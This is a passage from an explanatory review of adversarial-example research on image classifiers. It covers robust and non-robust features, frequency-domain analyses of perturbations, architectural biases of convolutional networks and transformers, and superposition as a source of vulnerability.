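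Later work found that this robustness is limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several others. When it could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels, a network trained on a robustified dataset was only about 12% accurate. They concluded that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust. In the replication by *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, changes of up to 8 levels reduced accuracy to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

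That paper attributes the gap to the dataset. Most perturbations that fooled the network at this budget also shifted the predictions of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that the perturbations exploited features the networks shared. When the researchers used the network to build a second robustified dataset, its images resembled those of the control. The first dataset had apparently kept its non-robust features, perhaps because a network can build robust features from non-robust ones. The procedure therefore shows that the training images affect robustness, but it doesn't cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones.

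### Labels that match only the perturbation

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version, the target is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so every bird gets the target "cat".
3. Use 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, of distance at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, that makes the network choose the target.
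4. Store the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images from scratch, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The researchers also used a restricted version of ImageNet, with nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects and a maximum distance of 3. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
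|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%. But a network trained on the fixed-target set would not learn to do this, because the dog pictures in that set have a different label.

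*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) points out that a network trained with random targets may still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its average agreement with the label is zero. If the perturbation then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target, the average agreement rises to 0.1, and a network can learn from this faint signal. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust to perturbations of distance 0.25. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features could account for some of the 63.3%, and more complex robust features might account for more.

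Fixed targets rule this out. A cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9 after the perturbation, so a new network that learns the feature will associate cats with the label "dog" and get ordinary cats wrong. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% with fixed targets, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of the main reasons for creating the fixed-target set.

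In the fixed-target images, the visible object and the perturbation both always predict the training label, but they lead to different answers on ordinary test images. A network that relies on the perturbation will label a bird correctly, while one that relies on the object will label it a cat, because the training images of birds were labelled that way. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label paired with the object in training 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

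Whether a network follows the perturbation or the object depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. When the attack could move each image by a distance of 2.5, the new network followed the perturbation 33.2% of the time and the object 27.3%. When the attack could change each value by at most 8 brightness levels, the network followed the perturbation 23.7% of the time and the object 40.4%. Networks can therefore learn non-robust features even when a robust feature predicts every label, but they don't always favour the non-robust ones.

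The fixed-target experiment also compensates for a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Goh points out that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one meets this definition. For example, r might always equal the label and barely respond to the adversary, while u is random noise of ±1 that the adversary can shift by 4. The mixture (r + u)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.71, which an attack reduces to about −2.1, although only r carries information about the class. If networks relied on mixtures like this, the perturbation would change only u. The new network would then learn to associate r with the wrong label and fail on the test set, but it did not fail in the experiment.

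### Adversarial examples that transfer

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture. According to the feature-based account, this happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature misleads all of them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this account by training five architectures on a fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the original test set after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures make this a limited test, but the result connects what a network can learn from the perturbations with how vulnerable it is to them.

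Nakkiran showed that an attack can also find perturbations that rarely transfer to other networks. Each step of the attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class, so the result should fool only the target. With a distance of up to 2.5, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against its target but only 1.7% of the time against a newly trained network. Ordinary projected gradient descent had a transfer rate of 82.5%. A new network trained on the non-transferring examples with fixed targets learned almost nothing from the perturbations. It scored 2.8% on the original test labels, instead of 33.2%, and gave the label of the next class 70.8% of the time.

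Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing other flaws in a network will not remove them all. They also note that the new dataset fits the trend across the five architectures, because its perturbations do not transfer between networks and a network trained on them learns nothing useful.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each perturbation shifted the average prediction of four other networks, trained from different starting parameters. The researchers divided this shift by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the image's class for the other networks too, and a value near 0 means that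 it exploited a flaw in the attacked network alone.

With a budget of one brightness level, 64% of successful attacks had a value below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three levels, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight, a common budget in CIFAR-10 studies. Flaws specific to one network therefore matter mostly for very small perturbations. The random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training returned 86% of the non-transferring examples to their correct class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Training only on non-transferring perturbations gave 11.3% test accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations.

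The same paper also tests sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. This method reduced the share of single-network flaws at a budget of one level from 64% to 28%. But the smallest perturbation that altered the shared features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

Transfer between networks is only indirect evidence of a feature in the data. The four comparison networks had the same architecture and training procedure as the target, so they might share a flaw that comes from the architecture or training rather than from the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes interference between features that share neurons as another source of vulnerability. The accuracy of networks trained on the perturbations is stronger evidence, because a flaw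 unrelated to the classes would not help a new network recognize ordinary images.

### Copying a network through its mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another's outputs. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. In another test, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

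These results show that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this kind of distillation passes on features, as they had proposed. For example, if the first network mistakes a horse on a green background for a frog, the second network learns from that label that green suggests "frog", which helps it classify real images. They add that a network's wrong answers are not always enough to copy it, since Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are also labelled with a network's wrong answers, and a second network learns almost nothing from them.

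This reply seems right about generalization, because a copied network can do well on new images only if the original had learned something that holds for them. But the clothing test shows that training on a network's answers can transfer what it learned about digits even when the training pictures contain no digits. Success on the test set therefore does not by itself prove that each perturbation contains a natural pattern of the target class.

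Li and colleagues object that a feature can predict labels without being useful for anything else. They compared supervised classification with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove noise. They trained networks with each method on robustified images and on images made with an ordinary network, as in the first experiment's control. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

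On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust features scored 0.65 in supervised classification and 0.07 in contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method, not "real" features.

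Their result narrows the original claim but doesn't contradict it, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as agreement with the label. The comparison also starts from features that a supervised network had selected, although Li and colleagues report similarly poor transfer for features taken from the other three methods. The result does count against the idea that any network trained on the same photographs will discover the same non-robust features, because the task the network learns also matters.

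### Costs on ordinary and distorted images

Useful non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. On tissue slides, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Because the targets were random, robust features may have contributed to this result.

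They also compared ordinary with adversarial training. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but it raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the test images with noise, blur, compression and other distortions. For retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on distorted ones. The pattern held for four of the five datasets. These results support a link between non-robust features and failure on out-of-distribution data, at least for artificial distortions. They did not test scans from other hospitals, and training on distorted images might have narrowed the gap.

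A feature that helps on average can still mislead a network on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 images that the adversarially trained one got wrong, and the reverse was true for 2,140 images. When the researchers removed high frequencies from those 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified up to 31.8% of them correctly. But transplanting the high frequencies into other images transferred the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, so their misleading effect depended on the rest of the image.

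Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 pictures from this group and added 873 others. The researchers interpret this as a stable weakness that moves from image to image. But some of the turnover would occur with any two networks, because each gets some borderline pictures right that the other gets wrong. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the effect comes from non-robust features.

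### Overfitting as a cause of adversarial examples

The new networks in the fixed-target experiment classified unseen images with 43.7% accuracy, so they were using real signal. If adversarial perturbations exploited only accidents of the training sample, the networks would have failed on those images. This accuracy is therefore hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's earlier proposal that adversarial examples result from overfitting and might be cured by better regularization. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The networks scored 44% with fixed targets and 55% with random ones.

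A network with enough capacity to fit random labels could become vulnerable by memorizing its training images or by picking up faint patterns that really do predict the class. The perturbation experiments support the second explanation for much of the vulnerability, and the first step in the capacity argument explains little of that part. Even the linear rule in the Gaussian example, which has two weights and can't memorize a large dataset, relies on a non-robust input because that input is the best predictor.

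The robustified dataset supports the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues argue that it refutes any claim that overparameterization makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset, since overparameterized networks trained on it became partly robust. The later attacks weaken this evidence, but accuracy against small perturbations still changed greatly while the network's size stayed the same.

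Memorization can still cause adversarial examples by itself. Nakkiran showed this with a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, in which 10% of the labels were reversed. With pixel values from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can tell them apart under perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust. Engstrom and colleagues note that without label noise or overfitting, standard networks do not become vulnerable on this dataset.

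## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

Adversarial attacks can succeed at low frequencies as well as high ones, and networks trained only on blurred images are just as easy to fool. Many researchers have assumed instead that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. This assumption fits the capacity argument, because if networks go wrong by using fine detail that people don't see, an attack should change mainly that detail, and blurring the image should undo the attack.

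### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to each spatial frequency with a Fourier heat map. For every wave, identified by its horizontal frequency i and vertical frequency j, they changed each test image X to

X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ,

where Uᵢⱼ is the wave scaled to length 1, v is the strength of the change, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The error rate on the changed images gives the colour of one point on the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

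An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to waves added to its input images at all but the lowest frequencies. Each wave had an L2 norm of 4, which changes a typical pixel by at least 0.07, more than twice the usual adversarial budget. But the waves were plain stripes, not optimized to fool this network. On ImageNet, certain single waves with an L2 norm of 24 reduced accuracy to less than 10% but left the images recognizable.

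Yin and colleagues made the same map for a network trained on images with random noise and an adversarially trained network. Both were far less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary network, but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the researchers added random noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

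### Noise, fog and contrast

The same trade-off appears with more natural kinds of damage. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues compared six networks on it, including two with a frequency filter in front and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The network with a high-pass filter had the lowest average accuracy, 68%. The other five had these accuracies:

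| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

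Noise training and adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and most kinds of blur but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Their explanation is that random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs have little energy at high ones, so noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore this detail and rely more on coarse content, which is what fog and contrast changes mainly alter. Consistent with this, the two training methods helped more against corruptions with a larger share of their energy at high frequencies.

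Frequency does not fully explain the errors on fog, since training on low-frequency noise did not reduce them. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest.

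One suggested explanation is that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph. Another possible reason is that fog also fades the objects behind it, which added noise does not do, so the two can look quite different even when they have the same spectrum.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption but one, even though the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes. A network can therefore become more robust to both noise and fog if its training images vary in enough ways.

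### When a perturbation counts as high-frequency

Yin and colleagues also computed the spectrum of adversarial perturbations. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on every test image and took the Fourier transform of the difference between the perturbed image and the original. The perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but were concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as the spectra of photographs are.

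A perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. It also contains a lot of fine detail, because most of the waves that make up an image have high frequencies. In a 32 by 32 image, 81% of the waves repeat more than eight times across the picture, so an evenly spread perturbation would have 81% of its energy in those waves.

Other measures give different results. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelets, which are short, localized waves, to split images into ever narrower frequency bands and compared each adversarial image with its original in every band. After the first split, the difference was larger in the high-frequency half. After further splits, the differences were largest in what the researchers call the high-frequency components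 of low-frequency bands. They measured each difference relative to what the image already contains in that band, so a perturbation of a given size counts for more where the image has little content.

The spectrum also depends on the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that changes the internal code from which a generative model produces the image, rather than changing the pixels directly. The resulting perturbations fool networks of many architectures and lie close to the lowest frequencies, while those from ordinary pixel-based attacks cover a broader range. Yin and colleagues had warned that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined because they depend on the attack. The spectrum of an attack's perturbations shows which frequencies that attack used, but a network might be just as easy to fool at other frequencies.

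### Attacks confined to chosen frequencies

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, therefore restricted the attack itself. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that also underlies JPEG compression, and modified each step of PGD:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, as usual.
2. Transform the gradient and set every frequency outside the chosen set to zero.
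3. Transform the result back, and move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of its sign.

Suppose the gradient of the loss for a four-pixel image is (0.3, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1). It is the sum of a constant part, 0.1 × (1, 1, 1, 1), and an alternating part, 0.2 × (1, −1, 1, −1). An ordinary attack step follows the signs of the whole gradient, so it adds stripes. An attack confined to the lowest frequency keeps only the constant part, so it brightens all four pixels equally. This also raises the loss, but by less than the ordinary step does for the same change per pixel.

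Taking signs can bring back some of the excluded frequencies, so the perturbation is only approximately confined to the chosen frequencies when the budget limits the change to each pixel. It is exactly confined when the budget limits the total distance, and Maiya and colleagues report the same pattern of sensitivity under that limit.

The frequencies at which attacks were most successful depended on the dataset. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most successful at high frequencies, and after adversarial training they were most successful at low ones. Networks trained on ImageNet, or on a reduced version called TinyImageNet, were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. Adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum but didn't reverse this trend. Maiya and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency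 nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that the belief that they are high-frequency came largely from testing only on CIFAR-10.

A second experiment measured how much accuracy on each dataset depends on low frequencies. During training, the researchers deleted a random share of the frequencies in one quarter of the spectrum, then tested the network on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

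The 2% does not necessarily conflict with the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which CIFAR-10 networks trained only on high frequencies did little better than guessing on complete images. Those networks were trained without any low frequencies, whereas random deletion leaves a tenth of them, which may be enough for a network to learn how to handle them.

Image size does not seem to explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, trained new networks on them, and report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes. Size could have mattered because a frequency counts as "low" relative to the finest pattern an image can hold. The finest stripes that fit in a CIFAR-10 image repeat 16 times across the picture. A typical ImageNet input is seven times as wide and can hold 112 repetitions, so 16 is a low frequency there. Networks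 for both datasets could therefore depend on details of the same size relative to the object and still appear to use different frequencies.

They also confined adversarial training to single frequencies, with 64 networks for each dataset. Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on. Those trained at middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range, while those trained at low frequencies had narrower protection. The researchers say this contradicts Yin and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that training with low-frequency perturbations does not help against such perturbations. But the two results seem compatible, because the network trained on fog noise did become less sensitive to low-frequency waves, although it failed to handle fog.

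Maiya and colleagues also varied the weight on low frequencies in the training perturbations. On ImageNet, increasing this weight made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, until robustness dropped sharply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, as one would expect if high frequencies matter more there.

### Small kernels

The architecture may also influence where perturbations lie. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes high-frequency perturbations to the small kernels of convolutional networks. The argument relies on the Fourier uncertainty principle, which states that a pattern confined to a small region of space cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies.

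A kernel with three weights (a, b, a) multiplies uniform areas by b + 2a, stripes that repeat every four pixels by b, and the finest stripes, which repeat every two pixels, by b − 2a. To keep uniform areas unchanged and block both kinds of stripes, it would need b + 2a = 1, b = 0 and b − 2a = 0, which is impossible. The five-weight kernel (⅛, ¼, ¼, ¼, ⅛) meets all three conditions.

A small kernel therefore makes some fine detail hard to exclude, but the network doesn't have to use it. The kernel (¼, ½, ¼) removes the finest stripes and halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels. Applying it twice reduces their contrast to a quarter. Several layers of small kernels can form a good blur if training produces the right weights.

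Earlier theory covers networks with no nonlinear units. Training a fully connected network of this kind leads to the solution with the smallest weights overall, while training a convolutional one with kernels as wide as the image favours solutions that use few frequencies, whether high or low. Caro and colleagues add a theorem that smaller kernels shift such a convolutional network towards high frequencies. Their proof sketch relies on an upper bound on the network's total response, which can rise even if the response does not, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

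One experiment compared four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with image-wide kernels, convolutional with small kernels, and locally connected. A locally connected network looks at small patches, as a convolutional one does, but has separate weights for each position. Only the small-kernel convolutional networks had strongly high-frequency adversarial perturbations, and the effect grew with depth. The effect therefore required both small patches and the same weights at every position.

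In another test, the researchers hid a faint pattern in every training and test image, one pattern per class, in a narrow band of frequencies. A network that detects the pattern can classify the images almost perfectly. Without it, linear networks of these kinds were right 35% to 41% of the time. With it, linear networks with three hidden layers had these test accuracies:

| Architecture | Low-frequency pattern | Medium-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
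|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Convolutional, image-wide kernels | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The researchers chose a different pattern strength for each band, so the columns cannot be compared. In the high-frequency column, only the small-kernel convolutional network fully used the pattern. The same kind of network with a single hidden layer reached just 54%.

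This result shows that capacity alone can't predict which signals a network will use. A linear network computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class, and the fully connected one could represent any such sum, including whatever the small-kernel network had learned. The fully connected network therefore had enough capacity to use the hidden pattern, which predicted every label, but it did not learn to do so.

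### Dataset and architecture combined

Maiya and colleagues attribute the spectrum of perturbations to the dataset alone, while Caro and colleagues attribute much of it to the architecture. Their experiments conflict less than their conclusions. To check that architecture did not matter, Maiya and colleagues repeated their analysis with one other network, a VGG-16. Both the VGG-16 and their ResNet-18 are convolutional networks with mostly small kernels, so comparing them could not reveal an effect of small kernels.

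Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful high-frequency information. They conclude that an architecture's bias and the statistics of the data must both favour high frequencies before a network learns them. An expanded version of their work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), covers five small datasets and compares the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was higher for convolutional networks with small kernels than for those with image-wide kernels, except on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

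The expanded version also compares pretrained ImageNet networks. Purely convolutional networks had the highest-frequency perturbations and vision transformers had lower-frequency ones. Hybrids of the two and networks built from multilayer perceptrons were in between. Among the transformers, those with larger patches had lower-frequency perturbations. The dataset was the same for all the networks, so it can't explain these differences.

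Most plausibly, the data determine which frequencies contain useful signals, and the architecture affects which of those signals the network learns. Some disagreement remains about ImageNet. Shao and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary convolutional ImageNet network had more power towards high frequencies than at low to middle ones. However, they summed the power of all the waves at each frequency, and there are more waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so the disagreement may come from how they measured power.

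Networks with lower-frequency adversarial perturbations were not more robust. In Caro and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD succeeded against every architecture at least 99.7% of the time. They also built a vision transformer with separate weights for each patch position. Its perturbations had even lower frequencies, but it was no harder to attack.

### Transformers and vision-language models

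More recent work on transformers mostly agrees with the architectural account. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images, then removed their high frequencies with filters of varying strength. When only low frequencies remained, convolutional networks did equally well on adversarial and ordinary images, so the part of the perturbation that harmed them was in the higher frequencies. Vision transformers did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the adversarial images with the same filtering. The researchers found the same contrast on two other datasets and with four attack methods.

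CLIP fits this pattern less neatly, although its image encoder is usually a vision transformer. According to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), CLIP is most sensitive at middle to high frequencies, and attacks on it concentrate there because a perturbation of a given size has more effect. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning and found that the first layer had become a low-pass filter, as one would expect if fine-tuning had trained the model to discard vulnerable detail. The model's attention had also shifted from the objects to stable regions that had little to do with the content of the image, so filtering was only part of its defence.

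The evidence is less direct for models that answer questions about images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when noise was added at the frequencies where they were best at detecting faint patterns. Because the noise was random, this result concerns general sensitivity more than worst-case attacks.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, asked Qwen2-VL-7B to rate how real an image looked. They tried up to 20 random high-frequency changes at a time, kept the one that moved the rating furthest in the wrong direction, and repeated this up to five times. The effects were often modest. The share of photographs that the model judged real fell from 89.0% to 71.5% for CIFAR-10, but only from 89.9% to 88.9% for ImageNet.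 The researchers left out low-frequency changes because they were visible, so they didn't test whether high-frequency changes are more dangerous than low-frequency ones.

A model can also fail when the strength of every frequency stays the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted images sideways or vertically and wrapped the pixels pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge. This changes only the positions of the waves. Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer in 6.2% of trials, and 16.8% of images had at least one shift that changed it. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Such perturbations don't appear in a plot of spectral power, and no frequency filter can remove them.

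### What blurring can and cannot repair

Low-pass filtering helps against some image corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a low-pass filter in front of the network raised accuracy from 57% to 88% on glass blur and from 77% to 83% on average across all corruptions. But it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on clean images, 8 on fog and 13 on contrast changes.

Filtering also weakens attacks that don't account for it. When Chen and colleagues filtered their adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose from zero to a peak of about 40%. They suggest that defences for these networks should concentrate on middle and high frequencies. But they computed the perturbations against unfiltered networks, and an attacker who knows about the filter can look for a perturbation that passes through it. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason defences based on JPEG compression failed.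 Their heat map showed that the ordinary network was vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker confined to low frequencies would still find errors.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, put this to a direct test on ImageNet. They first attacked an ordinarily trained network in one band of frequencies at a time, each 15 cycles per image wide. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% to between 3.0% and 6.8% for every band from 15 to 120 cycles, and to 17.5% for the lowest band. Only attacks on the very lowest frequencies were much weaker. With changes limited to 5 cycles or fewer, the network kept 50.6% accuracy. (These attacks, too, leaked somewhat into other frequencies.)

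They then trained new networks from scratch on low-pass images and attacked them using only the frequencies that remained:

| Highest frequency kept, in cycles per image | Ordinary network on filtered images | Network trained on filtered images | The same network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 34.9% | 0.7% |

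The attack reduced accuracy to 0.5% even for a network trained only on images with at most 10 cycles, which lack fine detail. Adversarial examples therefore don't require the high-frequency signals that Wang and colleagues emphasized. Evidently, either coarse images also contain non-robust features, or the networks have weaknesses that don't depend on features of the data.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also offer a reason why blurring sometimes works against attacks. An ordinary network can recognize many classes from low frequencies alone, and these predictions often stay the same under attack. When low and high frequencies point to different classes, however, the network usually follows the high ones. The network predicted the same class for several kinds of spider at low frequencies, and separated them only when finer detail was available. An attack can therefore succeed by disturbing the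 fine detail. A blur the attacker did not expect removes the disturbance and leaves the more stable low-frequency prediction.

Training a network to prefer coarse content gives little lasting protection either. Shao and colleagues made networks slightly more robust by scrambling the high frequencies of training images, but saw no gain when they filtered the images instead. Scrambling shifted the networks' sensitivity towards low frequencies much further than training on brain activity had, but it improved robustness less.

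## Interference between features that share neurons

Networks trained only on blurred images are still easy to fool, so fine detail can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. Another possible cause is the way a network stores features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A network can represent a feature, such as fur, as a direction in this space, so that more fur moves the point further in that direction. If two features have perpendicular directions, either can change without affecting the reading of the other. But a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons. A network can represent more features than that by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. A change in one feature then alters the readings of others, an effect called interference.

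### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the layer's two values by the two numbers of the feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the layer holds (1, 0). The readings are then 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so raising A lowers the others by half as much. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly.

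Errors appear when features occur together. With B and C both at strength 1, the layer's values are (−1, 0), and B and C are each read as 0.5. With all three features at strength 1, the values cancel to (0, 0), as if no feature were present. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most images.

An adversary can create combinations of features that ordinary images never contain. Suppose that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the adversary raises each of them by 0.05. Each one adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target's reading, so together they add 0.5. Raising the target itself by 0.05 would add just 0.05, and 100 changes with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the reading by about 0.05. The network can learn a threshold that filters out the interference in ordinary images, but a shift of 0.5 would exceed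 a threshold of, for example, 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the same kind of sum, taken over pixels instead of features.

### Toy models with adjustable crowding

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in a toy model where they could measure superposition exactly. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and is trained to restore them. It stores more features when each one is rarely present, so they controlled superposition through sparsity, training 30 networks with the chance that a feature is present ranging from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, limited to 10% of the average length of an input.

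Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The dip fits the interference account, because a feature that overlaps with only one other gives the adversary few small effects to combine. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the 30 networks were not tested on the same inputs. Gorton and Lewis think this made them underestimate the effect, since sparse inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to use.

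They also trained networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs, which reduced both vulnerability and superposition at a given sparsity. In the networks they examined closely, average interference was about half that in ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. The researchers conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are more vulnerable than others.

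### Predicting an attack from the arrangement

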